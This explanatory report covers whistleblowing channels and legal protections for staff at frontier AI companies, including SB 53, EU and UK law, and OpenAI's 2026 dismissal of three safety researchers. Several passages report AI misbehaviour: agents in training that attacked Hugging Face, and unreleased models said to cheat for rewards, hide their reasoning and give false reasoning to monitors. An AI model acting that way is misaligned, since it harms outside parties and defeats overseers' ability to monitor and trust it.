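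The wording of a complaint can affect how OpenAI handles it. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. An employee who writes that a test result looks alarming may get only a review of who saw the result. She has a stronger case for a formal investigation if she writes that the company missed SB 53's 15-day deadline and gives the dates, because she has then described a possible breach of the law.

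OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers more subjects than SB 53, since a concern about any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society can qualify. But OpenAI defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", so its policy may not help an employee who acted on a rumour. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, doubts that employees could enforce the promise. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains that internal policies generally create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim those rights.

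AIWI nevertheless called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations on the previous version, but it found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide both in practice, but an employee reading the policy would not know to expect them.

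### What the other developers have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not released. Anonymous reports go through an outside company's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer go to Anthropic's president. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

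| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and other service providers | The same people | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
| Who investigates | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or security staff | Compliance with subject-matter experts, without a formal investigation | Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer |
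| Independence from the managers concerned | Conflict check first, but a manager helps settle the outcome | No specific safeguard stated | President receives reports about the officer |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | None mentioned in AIWI's account |

Neither company routinely gives the decision to someone outside management. At Anthropic, the executive responsible for the scaling policy receives complaints that the company has broken it. He should understand the technical issues, but he may also have approved the decision that prompted the complaint. Anthropic commits to internal and external reviews of how well the system works, which AIWI considers a first among frontier developers.

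Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies by 27 January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), part of the non-profit's survey of AI companies, that it had a private policy that applied only to its own employees. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the three companies' investigators or appeals with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies may still have working channels, because SB 53 requires large developers to provide one and to notify covered employees of their rights. The law does not require them to publish the procedure.

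### What a board committee can order

OpenAI said in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release until the company had addressed safety concerns. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general recognised the committee's power to require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

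Halting a release would not have prevented the incidents of 2026, which came from agents in training and internal tests. The committee might be able to require a safeguard on a test, such as cutting off internet access. Its published powers don't include making the company notify a victim or reinstate an employee. To get either, a complainant would probably need the full board to use its general authority over management.

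Getting a complaint to the committee is also difficult. OpenAI's Compliance team decides whether to escalate a concern, and AIWI found no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with its decision. Anyone can still write to the committee, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* in October 2026, after OpenAI had dismissed them.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some of Anthropic's directors. It had five trustees when Anthropic described it in 2023, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust can therefore influence who supervises the executives, but choosing directors is a slow way to deal with a single complaint.

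### The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it would not enforce the terms. The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to create a way to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. In a response quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee.

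In July, whistleblowers took a related complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards.

OpenAI published a three-page complaints policy that October and replaced it with the current 13-page version in January 2026. It says the hotline started earlier, in April 2024, before the dispute over the exit agreements became public. SB 53 has since banned contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers, or breaches of the act, to their superiors, the attorney general or a federal authority. The act doesn't generally ban agreements against criticising a company in public, and it doesn't require a channel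 for raising concerns with an independent organisation, which the letter's signatories wanted.

### Choices in designing a channel

An anonymous complaint is safer to make but can be harder to investigate. OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. Its Integrity Line reduces this problem by letting investigators send questions to the person who made the report without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify that person.

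The content of a complaint can still reveal who wrote it, especially if only four people saw the test result it describes. Each answer to a follow-up question may rule out more people. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous employee, and that doing so is easier if only covered employees can use the channel. Opening the channel to the whole workforce increases the number of people who could have written the complaint.

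A quick response can conflict with a thorough one. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a monthly update would have come too late to stop it. But an investigation into who knew what may take months, and investigators who rush could blame the wrong person. A company would do best to decide within hours whether to pause the activity, then investigate more slowly. If a complaint shows that a critical safety incident has occurred, SB 53's 15-day deadline for telling Cal OES may start when the complaint arrives, not when the investigation ends.

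Inside investigators know the systems and can start immediately, but they work for the company whose conduct they are examining. Company lawyers have a particular conflict because their duty is to the company. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel independent of both executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control and with an option to report to it directly. Outside investigators have more distance but depend on the company for access. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which agreed in November 2026 to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

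### Signs that a channel is failing

AIWI suggests that companies track the number of complaints, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied complainants are with the process. A count of zero complaints may mean that the company has no problems, or that its employees don't know the channel exists. If nearly everyone reports anonymously, they probably fear punishment. Retaliation is hard to count because an employee who is denied a promotion may never learn why.

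Repeated warnings about the same fault are stronger evidence than a single warning, particularly when they have already reached senior management. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised security problems for years, including overly broad access to internal documents. According to Mediafax's account of the report, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, five people familiar with the matter said the warnings had reached executives and the board. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access and regularly checks the security of its internal tools. If the sources are right, management received the warnings but handled them badly, a problem that an anonymous hotline would not fix.

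Another warning sign is experienced staff resigning to speak publicly. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, left in October 2026 and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture. In passages quoted by thezvi, he said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Robinson's complaint was mainly about missing expertise, so it is only weak evidence about how OpenAI handles individual concerns raised by staff.

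### Whether to start inside

The best reason to raise a concern internally first is speed. A colleague with the right access can stop a test or close a security hole the same day, while an outside authority would first have to understand the system. Reporting internally also keeps the details of an unrepaired flaw away from people who might exploit it. It also creates a record of when the company learned of the problem, which may matter if a regulator later asks whether the company met a deadline.

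The main danger is that the complaint warns the people responsible. They could restrict access to the logs, let messages expire or agree on a story before any outsider asks for the records. An employee may want to copy documents as a safeguard, but OpenAI treats moving them outside its systems as theft unless the law protects doing so. A safer first step is to write down what she saw, when she saw it and where the original records are stored, and to ask the company in writing to preserve them. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

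People who report internally also risk retaliation. AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure is not the chance of being punished, because most whistleblowers report internally first, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021. They would account for most retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than going outside. Reporting only internally carries a legal risk too, because the Supreme Court has held that people who have not reported to the SEC cannot use the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law.

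The usefulness of an internal report depends largely on whether senior managers already know about the problem, which is one of the first questions AIWI tells employees to consider. Before the Hugging Face attack, an internal report might have given the staff who handled the July emergency one team's observations from May. But if executives did press employees to keep quiet about the German wiki, as some employees alleged, a complaint to the same executives would have achieved little. SB 53 does not require employees to report internally before they go to the attorney general.

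## Reporting to authorities, outside experts or the press

Legal protection for an employee who reports a safety concern outside her company depends on what she reports and to whom, and in California also on her job. The rules differ between California, the EU and the UK, but in all three she is safer writing to the right authority than talking to a reporter. Whistleblower law mainly limits what her employer can do to her. Trade-secret law and her contract help determine whether the company can sue over what she disclosed.

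### California's two rules

California's general rule, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. As published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it bans retaliation and forbids employers to adopt policies that stop employees from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency. It applies when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a breach of the law, and it also protects testimony to a public body holding an inquiry.

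SB 53 made this older rule more useful by outlawing several kinds of secrecy. According to the Institute for Law & AI, any employee can now report that her company missed the deadline for an incident report, published an incomplete transparency report or, if it is a large developer, broke its own safety framework. Before 2026, an engineer who knew that her employer had skipped a promised safety test might have had no breach of law to report.

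SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must meet the act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Neither would a risk to hundreds of people from separate events at different times. A cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out also falls outside the definition, whatever its scale.

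An employee needs reasonable cause for her belief about such a risk, but does not have to prove that the disaster would happen. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that campaigns for transparency, overstated this burden when she told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove the risk. But risks from AI are new and hard to quantify, so a cautious employee may still stay silent.

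A covered employee can take a warning of catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list, as published by the California Legislature, does not include Cal OES, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. An employee who tells Cal OES that her company missed a required report can rely on the general rule, because Cal OES is a government agency and missing the report breaks the law. If she tells Cal OES only about a danger, she may have no protection.

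Covered employees can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the appropriate authority. Their reports are as confidential as the companies' incident reports, and the attorney general may share them with the same officials. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor anonymised information about these reports every year.

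Authorities may not act on a warning even when the law protects the person who gives it. The Institute for Law & AI found that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Whom California leaves out

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press found that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed this to "covered employees". The change excluded freelancers, temporary staff and outside partners, in an industry where contractors often outnumber employees.

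A contractor who works full time for one developer under a long contract might persuade a court that she is legally an employee. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, notes that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. The firm suggests that developers make sure their contractors and service providers adopt compliant practices too.

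Outside evaluators are in a weaker position. In early 2026 the Institute for Law & AI found that SB 53 did not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting or for helping a government investigation. A developer could respond to an unwelcome report by giving the next contract to another testing firm. California has since enacted AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, which may change the position of some of these firms.

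Other laws protect more people and more kinds of reports than SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press compared it with federal rules for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard. SB 53 does protect covered employees who warn of a catastrophic risk, although the comparison presents it as offering no protection before harm occurs. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors as well as employees, and it can protect someone who reports a significant danger to a single person. A pending federal bill would also cover independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

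### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, subcontractors' staff, shareholders, board members, trainees, former workers and job applicants. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. Whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, but they do not have to raise the matter inside the company first.

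The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, is the natural recipient for reports about those models. In November 2025 it opened an encrypted online channel for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. The channel accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, and the Office's staff can send follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

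The directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats a rule's purpose, so a report of danger alone does not qualify. It also takes effect through each member state's national law. Someone employed in Paris can rely on French courts to enforce it, but someone in San Francisco who writes to the AI Office probably cannot.

UK law protects reports on a wider range of subjects. Under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a failing such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The Act sets no minimum number of victims. The failing can occur abroad and the obligation can come from foreign law, so a researcher in London could report a breach of SB 53. "Worker" includes agency staff and some contractors, but not people who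 are genuinely in business for themselves.

The conditions become stricter the further the information goes from the employer. A worker who reports to a regulator on an official list must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and within that regulator's remit. The UK has no single AI regulator, so the worker has to find one whose remit covers the problem, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data.

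Disclosure to anyone else, including a journalist, must also be reasonable in all the circumstances and not for personal gain. Normally the worker must already have told her employer or a listed regulator, or have reasonably feared reprisals for doing so. If no listed regulator covers the subject, a reasonable fear that the employer would destroy or conceal evidence is also enough. When the failing is exceptionally serious, she need not have made an earlier disclosure or had either of these fears, but the disclosure must still be reasonable and not for personal gain.

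| Recipient | California | EU, for breaches of the AI Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Any employee reporting a suspected breach of law; covered employees also for catastrophic danger | Not an official channel | Only on the stricter conditions for wider disclosure |
| US federal agency | Same as for the attorney general | Not an official channel | Same stricter conditions |
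| EU AI Office | Not on SB 53's list; uncertain under the general rule | Protected, including for contractors | Same stricter conditions |
| Outside safety organisation | Not protected by either rule | Probably not protected if the disclosure stays private | Same stricter conditions |
| Journalist | Not protected by either rule | Protected if an official report brought no timely action, if the public faces imminent danger, or if official reporting is likely to fail or lead to retaliation | Same stricter conditions |

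The EU directive protects reports to authorities and, under certain conditions, disclosures to the public. Sending a document privately to a safety organisation is neither, so a worker could be better protected if she publishes a finding than if she shares it only with experts who can check it.

### Confidentiality agreements and trade secrets

Most AI researchers sign confidentiality agreements, but a company cannot use one to block every report. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. In the UK, a contract term has no effect if it would prevent a protected disclosure. Workers also cannot sign away their rights under the EU directive.

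Agreements can still discourage speech that these laws don't protect. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. As the San Francisco Public Press notes, SB 53 does not mention companies taking back equity.

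Trade secrets raise a separate problem. Unpublished test results, prompts and descriptions of safeguards may all qualify as trade secrets, and a company can sue over their disclosure even after the person has left. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity under federal and state trade-secret law in two situations:

- They disclose the secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law.
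- They include it in a court filing made under seal, meaning that the public cannot read it.

This immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it protects people whom SB 53 leaves out. If an employer's confidentiality agreement with a worker does not mention the immunity, the employer cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that worker in a federal trade-secret case.

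However, the immunity covers only trade-secret claims. It does not stop a company from dismissing someone or ending her contract, or excuse her for breaking into a system to get a file. It also requires a suspected breach of law. A covered employee who reports a catastrophic danger may therefore have protection against dismissal under SB 53 but no clear immunity from a trade-secret claim if the company has broken no law. California's general whistleblower rule has a similar weakness, since it does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets.

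In the EU, a report that meets the directive's conditions can lawfully include a trade secret if the person making it had reasonable grounds to think that disclosing the secret was necessary to reveal the breach. In the UK, a disclosure is not protected if making it is a crime. This could affect a government evaluator whose work falls under the Official Secrets Act.

Under any of these laws, someone reporting a hidden test result should disclose no more than the recipient needs. The date, the model's name, the score and the location of the records may be enough for an investigator to request the rest. Disclosing the model's weights or working instructions for making a weapon would add danger without making the concealment any clearer.

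### An evaluator with an unpublished result

Suppose a large developer tests its new model and finds that it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The developer releases the model anyway and leaves the result out of its transparency report, but an evaluator knows about the test.

If she works for the developer in California, she can tell the attorney general or a federal agency. Leaving out the result probably breaches SB 53, so the general rule protects her whatever her job. If she is a covered employee, she can also report the danger itself. She can give the official the test result in confidence without trade-secret liability, because she suspects a breach of law.

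The trade-secret immunity still applies if she is a contractor or works for an outside testing firm, but neither California rule clearly stops the developer from ending the contract. The general rule might prevent the testing firm from dismissing her, though it would not require the developer to hire the firm again.

An evaluator in California who reports to the EU AI Office may not be protected, since SB 53 does not list that office and the US immunity covers only reports to American officials. If she worked in Berlin, the same report could be protected, even if she were a contractor. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that the developer had breached the AI Act, for example by failing to address a serious risk from a model on the European market.

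An evaluator may want an outside safety organisation to check a result. If she shared it in California, no statute would protect her, and the developer could sue her for breach of contract and disclosure of a trade secret. In London she would be safer if she told her employer first, waited for an answer and shared only what the organisation needed to assess the danger. A court would still have to decide whether her disclosure was reasonable.

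In California, going to a journalist would carry the same legal risks as going to the safety organisation, and she would have less control over what becomes public. In Berlin, she would normally have to report to the authorities first and give them three months to respond, or six in complex cases. She could go public sooner if the danger was imminent.

If the developer used the model only internally, she would find it harder to show a breach. SB 53 would require only a confidential summary to Cal OES, not a public report, and she might be unable to find out whether the summary included her result. The Institute for Law & AI observes that companies have a reason to tell staff what they have reported, since this prevents unnecessary complaints to the attorney general. Without that information, a contractor would have little basis for alleging a breach, though a covered employee could still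 rely on the danger itself.

### How people spoke out in 2026

Few of the insiders who made headlines in 2026 described using these official channels. In February, an Anthropic researcher announced that he was leaving, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left citing ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, estimated that the signatories made up about 8 to 10% of staff at these companies, in a post quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, which probably made it safer for others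 to do so.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues expressed more fear in private than in public. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed. According to PBS, Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

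On 5 October, Coxon told the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*. He said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path, and called for a slowdown in frontier AI development. The incident he cited, the Hugging Face attack, was already public, so his testimony mainly showed what an informed insider believed and gave regulators no hidden failure to investigate.

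David Robinson published his reasons for resigning from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and fixing problems as they appear makes periodic failures inevitable, and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* quotes him as writing, "The time for trial and error is over." He wanted slower, more deliberate planning and said stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside the companies. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his own.

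OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Robinson oversaw the documents OpenAI gave the public, so his account is useful for understanding how the company worked. But he criticised its culture, and the published extracts do not identify a test result that those documents concealed.

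Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) summarises a report that Axios published on 24 November, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources who knew about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. They said those models had become better at cheating during training to earn rewards, revealed less of their reasoning and sometimes gave false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

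An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down even at a cost. The spokesperson said the company had delayed a recent model's initial training to strengthen safety. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models.

The number of sources makes it unlikely that Axios had found only one or two disgruntled employees. It doesn't show how common the fears were among thousands of staff, and readers cannot check anonymous descriptions of unnamed models. Anonymity is also the main protection such sources have in California, because neither state whistleblower rule would cover their conversations with the journalist.

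Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Testifying to Congress could be safer for them than giving a press interview. California's general rule protects employees who give evidence to a public body's inquiry if the evidence concerns a suspected breach of law. A covered employee might also argue that a congressional committee is a "federal authority" to which she can report a catastrophic danger, though the statute does not define the term.

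### Private safety organisations

OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in the autumn led to a dispute about communication with outside experts. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Mikita Balesni denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the researchers said in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

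OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust beyond what their letter described and denied that the dismissals concerned safety advocacy. It added that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Neither side has published the material the researchers shared, so outsiders cannot judge whether sharing it was careless, harmless or justified.

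Supporters of legal protection can point to the shortage of expertise in government. The Institute for Law & AI wants Cal OES and the attorney general to have access to specialists who can assess catastrophic risks. An employee with an ambiguous test result might learn more from a METR researcher than from an official who had never seen such a test. The researcher could also tell her that the result was harmless, which would spare the company an investigation. Nightingale's discovery of the German wiki activity suggests that small outside groups can find things that official reporting has not made public.

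Companies worry about losing control of valuable information. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against their employers. He said his group also took companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously. A private organisation may have weaker security than the developer, and it has no public mandate to investigate or duty to act on what it learns. If any non-profit could qualify to receive reports, an employee could send details of a serious vulnerability to a group that can't understand them or keep them secure.

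Developers can also authorise the sharing, as OpenAI did when it let in METR's investigators. But the company then chooses the experts and decides what they may see, which is little help if the employee believes the company is hiding the result.

A limited protection would meet much of the objection. A legislature could approve organisations with suitable expertise and security, require confidentiality, and exclude disclosures of model weights and detailed weapons information. UK courts can already consider the recipient's identity and the danger involved when deciding whether a disclosure was reasonable, but an employee learns the court's view only after she has taken the risk. An approved list would tell her in advance which organisations she could go to. The dismissed researchers' letter similarly asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

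## Claims by employees punished for reporting

An employee who loses her job after reporting a safety failure may have a claim for retaliation. In California, she can complain to the state's Labor Commissioner within a year, or sue, generally within three years. She has to show that she made a protected disclosure, that her employer knew or suspected this, that it punished her, and that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove that it would have acted the same way anyway. Much can depend on whom the employee told, as OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni shows.

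### The dismissals at OpenAI

All three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They give different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. According to KJZZ, he said the company put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

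Wang said OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get IT to remove her access afterwards. According to the researchers' letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. The letter also says the three researchers dealt with outside organisations "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They denied leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for an article on new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor.

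OpenAI denies that safety advocacy was the reason. It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, OpenAI would have had an ordinary security reason to object, whatever the researchers' motives.

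By early December 2026, no news outlet appeared to have reported a legal claim by any of the three. They may have made one anyway, because a complaint to the Labor Commissioner or a private arbitration can begin without publicity. They also had most of the one-year period left to file with the Commissioner.

### Whether the law protects the disclosure

LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) explains that Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower rule, covers reports inside the company as well as to a government agency. It applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the problem. Both points help safety staff, who are paid to find faults and often describe them to colleagues who have seen the same data.

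OpenAI therefore couldn't defeat a claim by Korbak just because discussing failures was his job. The harder problem for Korbak is that METR is a private organisation. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations and that there probably shouldn't be one. He wrote this before the researchers published their letter, and he reserved judgment on whether OpenAI had treated them fairly.

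Korbak's lawyers could argue that METR was standing in for OpenAI's own investigators, since OpenAI had invited it to examine the attack. The statute's wording makes this argument difficult. Inside a company, the statute protects reports to a person with authority over the employee or to another employee who can investigate or correct the breach, and METR's staff were neither.

The three could better base a claim on what they told people inside OpenAI. Korbak says he repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor the reasoning of AI agents, according to RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026). If he told a manager, he told someone on the statute's list. He would still need reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a breach of law, such as a departure from OpenAI's published safety framework. If he counts as a covered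 employee under SB 53, reasonable cause to believe he was reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk would also be enough.

The exact wording would matter. A memo arguing that monitoring will become harder as models improve is probably too general to support a claim. An email warning that a particular model is about to launch without a check that the published framework requires would be much stronger. None of the three has published such a message.

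### What the employer knew and did

To prove retaliation, an employee has to show what the people who dismissed her knew about her report. Their suspicion can be enough, because section 1102.5 also applies when an employer believes that someone has reported a breach or may do so. A company that receives an anonymous complaint and dismisses the wrong person for it can therefore still be liable.

In a large company, one team may receive a warning and another may investigate the person who gave it. OpenAI could say that its investigators looked only at access logs and did not know what Korbak had told his managers. Messages between the investigators and the managers would help a court decide whether that was true. If the researchers did talk to directors and executives about their outside contacts, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that senior people knew nothing of their concerns.

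Dismissal counts as punishment, and so can lesser measures if they materially affect the terms or conditions of someone's job. A researcher might keep her title and salary but lose access to the models she studies, which could end her work as effectively as a demotion. She would need records of what access she had before and what her colleagues kept.

### The link and the burden of proof

The employee has to show that her disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. Useful evidence includes punishment soon after the disclosure, changes in the employer's explanation, and milder treatment of colleagues who broke the same rule.

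An employee's claim is stronger if written evidence connects the report to the discipline. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says he sent the board a memo about weak protection against espionage and received an official warning from human resources for doing so. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's account that the company then questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty. OpenAI said in 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure. A warning letter like the one he describes would still show that management objected to the report itself.

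Once the employee has shown that her disclosure contributed to the employer's action against her, section 1102.6 requires the employer to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. The employer must show that this is highly probable, not just more likely than not. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), California's Supreme Court confirmed that courts must use this test instead of an older one that was more favorable to employers. SB 53 sets the same test for covered employees.

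To defend Wang's dismissal, OpenAI would need its written rules, its access records and examples of how it had treated other staff. In a statement that Financial Express published, the company promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. If it had only given warnings to other employees who opened a restricted email, dismissing Wang would look suspicious. If the access records showed that she had repeatedly read confidential messages, OpenAI could win even if some managers also disliked her views.

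A further difficulty is that Korbak and Balesni themselves say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside groups. If a court believed them, it would have good evidence that this contact motivated OpenAI, but California probably doesn't protect such contact. They would have to prove that their internal warnings also played a part.

Wang has a similar problem if she relies on her public advocacy. According to the researchers' letter, she coined "pacing", the term that gave the July open letter its name, but OpenAI's chief scientist also signed that letter and kept his job.

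Other disputes also depend on the employer's motive. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing would help her in court, but a judge or jury would still have to decide whether the discrimination complaint was genuine.

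Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer sued in a California state court, claiming that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok. His reported concerns included discriminatory bias as well as safety. The bias concerns may help his case, because existing law bans many kinds of discrimination, while a new danger from AI may not break any law.

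### Interim orders and final remedies

A lawsuit can take years, so California lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime, such as one that puts her back in her job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the employer broke the law, and it must consider whether the punishment might discourage other employees from speaking up. SB 53 gives covered employees the same option.

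The three researchers say their dismissals have had this effect on former colleagues. That would support a request for an interim order, but only after they had identified a legally protected disclosure. The order would not stop OpenAI from disciplining them for unrelated misconduct.

An employee who wins can recover damages for lost pay and other harm, plus her legal fees, and the court can order the employer to reinstate her or end an unlawful policy. She can also receive a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of Section 1102.5. This penalty is small compared with pay at a frontier developer, or with the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI, so in many cases the dispute over damages would mostly concern lost shares.

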